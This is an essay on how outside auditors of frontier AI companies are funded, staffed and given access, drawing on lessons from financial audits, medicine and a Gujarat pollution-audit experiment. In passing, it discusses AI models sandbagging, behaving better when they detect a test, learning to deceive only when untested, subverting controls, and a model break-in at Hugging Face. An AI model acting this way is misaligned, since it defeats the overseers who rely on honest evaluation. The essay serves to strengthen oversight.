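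A fee limit would not rule out this arrangement either. Even if all of the $1 billion that Anthropic has planned over five years went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, a much smaller specialist AI business within Accenture, leads the work and could come to depend on it as Duncan's team depended on Enron.

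Small evaluators would almost automatically exceed the limits on income from a single client. An evaluator that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17 percent of its income from each, on average. To keep every client at or below 10 percent, it would need at least ten clients of similar size, but fewer than ten frontier AI companies buy this kind of work.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging for evaluations. Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee, arguing that evaluators deserve proper pay and that older industries work this way. It does not accept fees that depend on the outcome, or grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in its evaluation. These rules closely resemble accountants' rules on shares and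 fees, but the published version sets no limit on income from one client.

METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies, but it accepts a significant number of free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars and that METR is therefore not financially independent.

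This seems half right. Tokens for testing Anthropic's model are like the samples a food inspector takes from a factory, which nobody would expect the inspector to pay for. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for and could lose after a dispute. METR could answer most of the objection by publishing what the tokens would have cost and paying for those it doesn't need for an evaluation.

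### Access, jobs and friendships

An evaluator who takes nothing from a company still depends on it for access. SE Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they cause trouble. This is the intimidation threat, and financial auditors are better protected against it. A listed company needs a signed audit report every year, and an American one that changes auditors must disclose recent disagreements with the old one. Brundage and colleagues write that individual contracts govern access to AI companies. The public rarely sees these contracts, and the developer can use them to influence what outsiders examine, when they examine it, and what they publish.

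METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold shows that this pressure to soften criticism does not always work. One case is weak evidence of how often the pressure works, because readers never see what an evaluator's criticisms said before they were softened.

Jobs are a more concrete problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, went through the conflict-of-interest checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum wrote for its members and looked for gaps. The checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation works for the AI company or a direct competitor at the same time. It does not ask about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. Bak-Coleman found cases of each kind:

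- One evaluator on METR's study of AI research at Anthropic this autumn was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the persuasion risks of AI, and whom OpenAI credited in the system card for its model GPT-4o, later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for the nonprofit Transluce.

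None of this shows that anyone changed a finding, but older fields would have required more disclosure. For example, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

An auditor may also have ties to the company's competitors. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire could be too harsh on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the Forum's rules would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI, and that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

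Friendships and marriages are harder to regulate. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. That is correct if the accountant's spouse is on the client's board, but accountants with ordinary friendships at a client have to judge how close the tie is, and many would probably stay on the job.

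### The effective altruism objection

Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and its donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety and benchmarking groups are too close to the leading companies.

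Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes how billionaires who invest in AI companies also give to charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks many would.

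SE Gyges links $10 million of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic. METR received the money from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, funded that programme and gets most of its own money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. SE Gyges suspects that everyone understood from the start that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof.

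METR points to donors with little connection to the movement, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Bak-Coleman expected such replies, including that former employees have sold their shares. Bak-Coleman answers that the objection is to the structure and how it looks to outsiders, whatever the individuals intend.

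The critics worry that evaluators will go easy on Anthropic because the evaluators' donors own part of it. A grant that passes through two organisations gives less influence than a direct fee, and neither critic documents a donor interfering with a result. They also worry that evaluators and safety staff think alike. People who joined the field because they feared losing control of AI will probably look hard for that danger, and may even exaggerate it, while giving less attention to biased hiring or bad medical advice. Hiring some evaluators from hospitals, banks or consumer protection would help more with this than rules about money, which don't address it.

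### An experiment in Gujarat

There is good evidence that changing how auditors get their work and pay can change what they report, although it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants have to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, 240 plants continued as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things together:

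1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same chimneys again. These "back-checks" showed whether the auditor's reading was plausible.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

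Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). According to the back-checks, 59 percent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

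Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and the difference remained between their reports under the two arrangements, so it was not simply a result of the old system attracting dishonest people. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed because the plants got all the changes together. Random assignment without back-checks might have had much less effect, since auditors could have taken the fee and made up the readings.

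How far this carries over to AI depends first on whether anyone can do a back-check. A second team cannot measure whether "catastrophic risk is low" the way a second engineer can measure the true concentration of dust in a chimney. But it can repeat narrower tests, such as whether a safeguard blocks a given list of attacks.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors with similar skills, while AI has about half a dozen frontier companies and a few specialist evaluators. Few teams besides SecureBio can test whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, so a lottery might have only two or three candidates. There may also be less misreporting to remove, because the auditors in Gujarat were inventing numbers and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant, but an AI company that takes part voluntarily could refuse the auditor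 it drew.

Expecting an 80 percent improvement in AI audits would therefore be wrong. But the finding that the same auditors report differently under different incentives probably applies to AI too, since it depends little on what they are measuring. A modest version for AI would need perhaps three qualified teams for each kind of risk, a random draw to assign teams to companies, and another team to repeat a tenth of the tests.

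### Other ways of paying

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls them. An organisation that reviews itself gets 0, a second team under the same management gets 1, and a separate organisation that the auditee pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the auditee appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access. Accenture would get a 2. METR is hard to place because donors pay it, but Anthropic chose it and can end its access.

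A company can pay its auditor directly, which is quick, needs no new law, and puts the cost on whoever creates the risk. It can reduce the auditor's dependence by letting independent directors choose the auditor and by signing a contract for several years that managers cannot cancel. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Even with these measures, direct payment scores no higher than a 2.

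**Pooled funds and levies.** Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by some of these companies, would organise the effort and provide the initial money. This removes the link between a company's fee and its own result. However, a fund that the companies control could still favour evaluators they are all comfortable with, and a company could stop paying. A compulsory levy keeps companies from opting out, and it also avoids the favouritism if someone other than the companies runs it. Operators of American nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of their regulator's budget, but they do not choose the government inspectors who work at their plants.

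**Governments** can pay for audits from taxes and give inspectors legal powers, but they also have their own interests, such as winning a race with another country or avoiding embarrassment. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. An evaluator in that position may be independent of the AI companies and still hesitate to publish a result that the White House dislikes.

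Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to pay for accurate audits. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories from the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they covered. Insurers could likewise fund audits of AI agents that might delete a customer's data or approve false invoices. This arrangement is less suited to catastrophes, because a disaster could cost more than all the insurers have, and an insurer that excludes such losses from its policies has little reason to pay anyone to study them.

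**Philanthropy** lets evaluators examine questions that neither companies nor governments want to fund. Tech Policy Press calls this funding unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession. Donors may also hold stakes in AI companies, so evaluators should publish the names and relevant investments of their large donors.

Of the five options, a compulsory levy, with a body outside the industry choosing the auditors, seems best for regular audits. It is the only one that makes companies pay without letting them choose their auditors, and its funding would not depend on voluntary contributions. However, it needs legislation. Until that passes, a pooled fund that assigns auditors by lot would improve on each company hiring its own, and donors could keep paying for work that checks the official auditors.

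### How strict the rules can be

Qualified people would be harder to find than money. If each of the six companies in the accord paid a levy of $20 million a year, a tenth of what Anthropic plans to invest in its work with Accenture, the fund would have $120 million a year. That would pay for 240 people at $500,000 each, including overheads. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has about 35 staff by SE Gyges's account, and only some of them evaluate models. Hiring 200 more people of the same quality would be difficult, and the obvious place to recruit them is the AI companies.

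A strict ban on former employees would therefore exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are built. Suppose an evaluator has 12 technical staff, of whom two recently worked at Anthropic and three at OpenAI. A rule that bars people only from evaluating their former employer leaves ten for Anthropic and nine for OpenAI. A rule that bars anyone who recently worked at any frontier company leaves seven for either. But the narrower rule would let a former Anthropic employee who still owns Anthropic shares evaluate OpenAI, and that person would gain if the evaluation damaged OpenAI.

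Rules on shares can be much stricter with little downside, because a person can sell shares without losing any expertise. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The ban should also cover its direct competitors. Forbidding job talks with the company during an evaluation has few drawbacks too, as does disclosing jobs and consulting from the last four years.

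Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. The period after an evaluation is harder to impose, because an evaluator who examines all six companies and must then wait a year before joining any of them is shut out of most of the best-paid jobs in the field. Some good people would refuse the work on those terms. Paying evaluators part of their salary while they wait, as some banks do, would reduce the problem, and a levy could cover the cost.

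Auditors could handle the remaining cases with a compromise from medicine. Bak-Coleman describes the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a drug's maker or a competing maker join the discussion but not vote on recommendations that those ties affect. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to an audit team how OpenAI trains its models and where problems are likely, while colleagues without that history decide what the evidence shows and write the conclusion. The team would keep most of the engineer's knowledge, but this only works if it has enough people without conflicts who can understand what the engineer tells them.

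### When the auditor is an AI model

Another response to the shortage of experts is to have AI models do part of the audit. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident already used AI agents for much of their analysis. A model doesn't own shares in the company or have former colleagues there, but it can have the same weaknesses as the system it examines. If both come from the same model family, a trick that works on one will often work on the other.

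Ghanem and Al-Bander express this with a standard piece of probability. Suppose the auditee misses a certain kind of fault with probability p_A and the auditor misses it with probability p_B. Let A equal 1 if the auditee misses the fault and 0 if it does not, and define B in the same way for the auditor. The product AB is 1 only when both miss, so the average of AB is the probability that both miss. The covariance of A and B is the average of AB minus the product of their separate averages:

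Cov(A, B) = P(both miss) − p_A p_B

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Substituting this and rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

If both probabilities are 0.1 and the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the result is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If ρ is 0.5, it is

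0.01 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055

or 5.5 percent. Looked at another way, an independent auditor overlooks 10 percent of the faults that the auditee missed, while the correlated one overlooks 55 percent of them. Each is still right 90 percent of the time when tested alone, so testing the auditor by itself would not reveal the problem.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little because they tend to miss the same problems. If the misses of every pair of auditors have correlation ρ, then n auditors are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent auditors, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2.

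Ghanem and Al-Bander also model the source of the correlation as a shared component that sometimes makes everyone miss a fault for the same reason. The rest of the time, each party's chance of missing it is independent. To match the example, the shared cause must occur about 5.3 percent of the time, and each party must have a 5 percent chance of missing the fault when it does not. Adding any number of auditors from the same family could then reduce the 5.5 percent chance that everyone misses the fault only to 5.3 percent, while replacing the one auditor with an unrelated one of equal skill would reduce it to 1 percent.

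The right value of ρ is uncertain, even though the formula itself is certain. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, with a human team, a second agent from the same family and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumed values, including that 90 percent of the second agent's misses have a shared cause, so it illustrates the model rather than estimating how real audits perform.

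Measurements of real models suggest that the correlation can be high. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would. By the formula above, their average correlation was about 0.44. Switching to another company's model may therefore help less than expected, perhaps because developers train on similar data.

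People have correlated blind spots too. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite, Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Some problems are hard for everyone. If a team's evaluators all trained at the same few companies, the correlation ρ between their blind spots is probably well above zero. That is a better reason to recruit from elsewhere than suspicion about their motives.

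Before relying on a model, an auditor can estimate ρ by planting known faults in a copy of the system. Suppose the auditor plants 1,000 faults, and the company's checks and the auditing model each miss 100. If about 10 faults appear on both lists of misses, the model is a nearly independent check. If 55 do, the auditor should examine those 55 and give that kind of fault to a different model or a person. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and nobody can plant a fault that nobody has thought of, so the true overlap may be larger.

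## Agreeing what the auditor may see and publish

An auditor with no financial or personal ties to a company can still end up with the conclusion the company wants if the company controls what the auditor may see and publish. Similarly, if a restaurant owner lets a food inspector see only the dining room, picks the day of the visit and can block publication, diners will learn nothing about the kitchen, even if the inspector is honest.

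By law, a British company's auditor may see its books at any time and question its employees, and anyone who knowingly gives the auditor false information commits a crime. An AI evaluator usually has only a contract with the company. The dates in that contract also matter, because an evaluator who gets a model five days before launch and sees something odd on the fourth day has too little time left to find out why before launch.

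Medicine has good evidence that control over publication can distort the record. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues traced 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Journals had published only 14 of the other 36, and 11 of those 14 articles read as if the drug had worked. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, compared with 51 percent of all 74 in the regulator's assessment. Leading journals now refuse to publish a trial unless it was registered before the first patient joined, so outsiders can see when a result is missing. AI evaluators can get some of the same protection by announcing each assessment before it begins.

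### What each kind of access can support

| What the auditor can use | A claim this can support | A claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: the auditor sends prompts and reads the replies, as a customer would | "The chatbot refused 98 percent of these 5,000 harmful requests" | "The model is unable to help with an attack" |
| Partial internals, such as the model's written reasoning, a version without safety filters, or copies saved during training | "Without its filters, the model answered 60 percent of the requests" | "The model is not hiding any abilities" |
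| Full weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which let the auditor retrain the model and study its internal calculations | "Even after we retrained it on biology papers, the model scored below an expert" | "Somebody checks what the model does inside the company" |
| Documents, logs and staff | "In October the monitoring system covered 97 percent of internal use" | "The model could not get around the monitoring system" |

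An auditor who can only query a model can estimate how often it behaves a certain way. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 3,000 test conversations. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^3000. This is 5 percent when p ≈ 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But this assumes that real conversations resemble the test and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

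The last assumption is doubtful for recent models. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or it may sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that METR had little information about the model.

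More access helps an auditor detect when a model is failing tests on purpose. An auditor who can read the model's reasoning may find a plan to fail there, although the reasoning may also omit it. With access to the weights, the auditor can retrain the model on a few correct answers, which often reveals a hidden ability. Deeper access can also help the company, because an auditor who cannot see how the safeguards work may overstate a danger.

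Each row of the table lets an auditor check different things, so a later row does not replace the earlier ones. An auditor with the full weights but no documents cannot tell whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts. To check whether two managers approved a release, an auditor needs the minutes of the meeting, not the weights. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. This seems better than arguing about "employee-level access", since employees differ a lot in what they can see. It also makes a refusal of access easier to interpret, because everyone knows which claim the missing evidence was for.

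### What evaluators got before September

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Some evaluators already had more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose before it wrote the public report. Access had improved a good deal by then, but the companies still controlled much of the evidence readers could see.

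The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the case for going further. In September the heads of several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September. Besides the conditions on money and editorial control, the signatories asked for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. They also wanted private conversations with staff and unfiltered contact with the board. They accepted redactions, but only within a time limit and to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. They asked for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, for unflattering conclusions.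 Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that would do this work, so they would benefit from generous terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have a less obvious interest in evaluators getting more access.

OpenAI replied with its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions. OpenAI also wants to give partial access to people who test its safeguards. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

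### The negotiations over publication

AI companies offered less in private negotiations than they had promised publicly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

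The report relies on anonymous sources, but the companies' replies partly confirm it. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Anthropic must approve reports by new firms until those firms know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It normally removes confidential details, and evaluators are allowed to disclose that the cuts were large.

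Anthropic's distinction is odd. A new firm may well misunderstand a model, and Anthropic should be able to point out mistakes, but it doesn't need a right to approve the report to do that. If Accenture counts as a new firm, the right would also cover Anthropic's largest announced arrangement, where the evaluator already has commercial reasons to soften its criticism.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

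OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things it will check: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would give it away.
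- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will choose its own priorities within that run and can use saved copies of the model, records of its attempts and monitoring data. A test of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned.
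- Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives many of the pilot's terms. These and the terms Apollo has disclosed can be compared with the Forum's letter.

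| The Forum's letter | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Transluce gets a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI decides on requests for more. |
| Private, candid conversations with staff | If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. |
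| Redactions only for a few listed reasons | OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". |
| Public release of findings | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce can take concerns to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted findings. |
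| Openness about access and terms | Transluce and Apollo may both describe what OpenAI withheld and how this affected their conclusions. |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the worst of these terms. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the safety committee but not the public. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since competitors can learn what is coming from a report on an unreleased model. But delaying publication by a few months would serve the same purpose.

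Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo can see the logs, it can check the claim and publish it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a statement and may report a refusal. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important facts in writing, and a formal statement is better evidence than an informal remark. But financial auditors do not need the client's confirmation before using what an employee told them.

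Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

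On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported a sharper complaint. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI understood the pilot to cover only "one part of one model's training". Even before that, Apollo thought the terms were too weak for a credible embedded evaluation. The dispute will be hard to judge until Apollo publishes, but a check on part of one model's training could not support a claim about how OpenAI trains models in general.

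The pilots are also short, whereas Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Still, OpenAI voluntarily admitted four outside groups, and access to records of a frontier training run is much more than evaluators could expect a year ago.

### Why companies hold back

AI trade secrets are easy to leak. A single sentence about how a company makes training cheaper could save a competitor months of work, and the leak can't be undone. Companies fear that embedded evaluators will take such knowledge to rivals, according to Reuters, and evaluators do work at several competing companies. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from embedding at two companies at once.

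Giving auditors access also creates security risks, because each person who can reach a model's weights is another person a spy could bribe and another account a hacker could steal. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier companies, on how to give outsiders access securely. Publishing some findings would also be dangerous. A report that explains exactly how a model helped design a virus would help people who want to make one. If a report describes a security flaw before the company has fixed it, attackers can exploit the flaw.

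The companies also see a smaller role for outside work than the evaluators do. Frontier Model Forum (2025) says third-party assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise "in appropriate contexts", in support of the companies' own teams. A company that sees an assessment as expert help will want to choose the topic.

Evaluators mostly accept that companies have some genuine secrets. Brundage and colleagues write that many details relevant to safety should often stay confidential. But an auditor may need the same document as evidence that the company needs to keep secret. The rewards a company uses in training are among its most valuable secrets, and they also show whether it rewarded a model for deceiving people. An evaluator who cannot see them has to trust the company on the point that most needs checking.

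Protecting secrets is a good reason to restrict what information evaluators take off site, but a weaker reason to restrict what a few vetted people see on site, because a company's own researchers also know its secrets and change jobs. Having staff watch the evaluators would protect secrets, but employees will be less candid in front of a colleague. The ban on working at two companies is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have stopped METR from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn, and few other organisations could compare the two.

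### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum's letter recommends AEF-1, the Forum's own standard for independent evaluations, as one model for terms. Under AEF-1, the company must not control the evaluator financially or organisationally. It also contains the conflict-of-interest checklist in which Bak-Coleman found gaps. METR has used the standard, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot.

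SecureBio, which tests biological risks, helped develop AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard. AI developers may not redact its results to conceal how a model performed or to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological information and protected intellectual property. Whenever it redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions, so readers can judge how much to trust what remains.

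Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard, at about 19 pages, still ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. It also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator's fear of losing future access is harder to write rules about, because a company can always say that it dropped a critic for some other reason. Transluce has reason to feel that fear now. It plans a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, with broader access, but the two have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating them while it writes about the pilot. Signing the terms of both assessments before starting either would be safer, but a checklist can't ensure that this happens.

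### What accountants do when evidence is missing

ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, gives financial auditors fixed wording for missing evidence, which depends on how much the gap could matter. Suppose a company keeps a tenth of its stock in a foreign warehouse that the auditor could not visit. The auditor gives a qualified opinion, which says that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the missing stock count. If the company cannot produce records for most of its sales, the possible error could be "pervasive", meaning that it could affect the accounts as a whole. The auditor then gives a disclaimer, stating that they express no opinion.

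Before disclaiming an opinion, the auditor has to look for other evidence. If managers refuse to provide evidence, the auditor asks them to reconsider and then goes to the board. Under the stricter American standard, AS 3105 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the auditor should ordinarily disclaim when the client imposes a significant restriction. The American securities regulator does not accept a listed company's annual accounts with a disclaimer or an opinion qualified for missing evidence, so managers have a strong reason to give the auditor access.

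An AI auditor can borrow most of this. Suppose a company makes two claims about a chatbot: that it deceives users in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and that its training did not reward deception. The company lets the auditor test the chatbot but refuses to show the training records. A tempting way to word the result would be "We found no evidence that training rewarded deception." This is true, but it would also be true if the auditor had spent the month on a beach. A better report would treat the claims separately:

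> **Claim 1: The chatbot deceives users in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.** The released version deceived the user in 4 of our 10,000 test conversations, which supports the claim for conversations like the ones we tested. **Claim 2: Training did not reward deception.** We express no conclusion. On 12 January we asked for the records of what the company rewarded in training. The company refused, citing trade secrets, and also refused to let us read them on its premises. Our test conversations cannot replace these records, because a model that learned to deceive only when it detects no test could have passed.

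The report should not then call the chatbot trustworthy overall. Accountants who disclaim an opinion on a set of accounts generally may not also give a favourable opinion on one part of them.

Suppose the company trained the model on 40 kinds of task and shows the records for 31 of them, which all look fine. A qualified conclusion may fit: "Except for the possible effects of the nine kinds of task whose records the company withheld, we found that training did not reward deception." The auditor also has to ask who picked the nine. If exactly one of the 40 rewarded deception and the auditor had skipped nine at random, the chance of missing it would be 22.5 percent (9/40). If the company knew which one it was and chose what to withhold, the chance could be 100 percent. The nine may also matter more than their number suggests. If they include all the tasks in which the model worked for hours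 without supervision, the auditor should disclaim.

Under international rules, accountants must also turn down an audit if the client's proposed limits would force a disclaimer, unless the law requires the audit. By that rule, Apollo might have had to refuse OpenAI's pilot. Researchers at Nightingale told EconoTimes that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Accepting the pilot still seems defensible to me as a trial, because Apollo can publish what it was unable to assess and nobody else has a right to look. It would be a bad precedent for a yearly audit, because a company could get little from it beyond association with a well-known auditor.

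### Protecting secrets without hiding findings

Secure rooms are the easiest fix to adopt. In American patent cases, courts often let one company's experts read a rival's source code on an offline computer in a locked room. AI auditors could read training records the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company should not be able to see which files the auditors open, since that would reveal what they suspect. A neutral party could keep the computer's logs and release them only if a leak is suspected. A secure room also helps only if it gives auditors access to the evidence they need. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked at OpenAI's offices and still could not query the model involved.

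Brundage and colleagues propose having an AI model summarise material that is too sensitive to show anyone. This is riskier, especially if the company supplies the model. An auditor should at least compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

A redacted report needs a second reader to check that it is still fair. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the board and sometimes to regulators, but neither would necessarily make this check. Someone whom both the auditor and the company accept could read both versions and judge whether a reader of the public one would reach the same conclusion. The report could also list each cut with its length and the reason for it. When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about redactions, it goes first to its contact there, and then to executives or the foundation's safety committee, none of whom is a neutral referee.

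Standard contracts would spare each evaluator from negotiating alone with a much larger company. Stan describes a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without company consent. Most companies probably won't agree to that. A more modest contract could set a deadline for redactions, limit the grounds for them, let evaluators disclose every refusal, and allow the company to end access early only for a security breach. But nobody yet knows how much access is enough, and companies may give no more than the contract requires. A contract that expires after a year would reduce that risk.

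Legal protection mainly helps people who test AI products without an invitation. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice may break its terms of use, lose the account and face a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for better protection. Computer security has a partial precedent. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue them or close their accounts.

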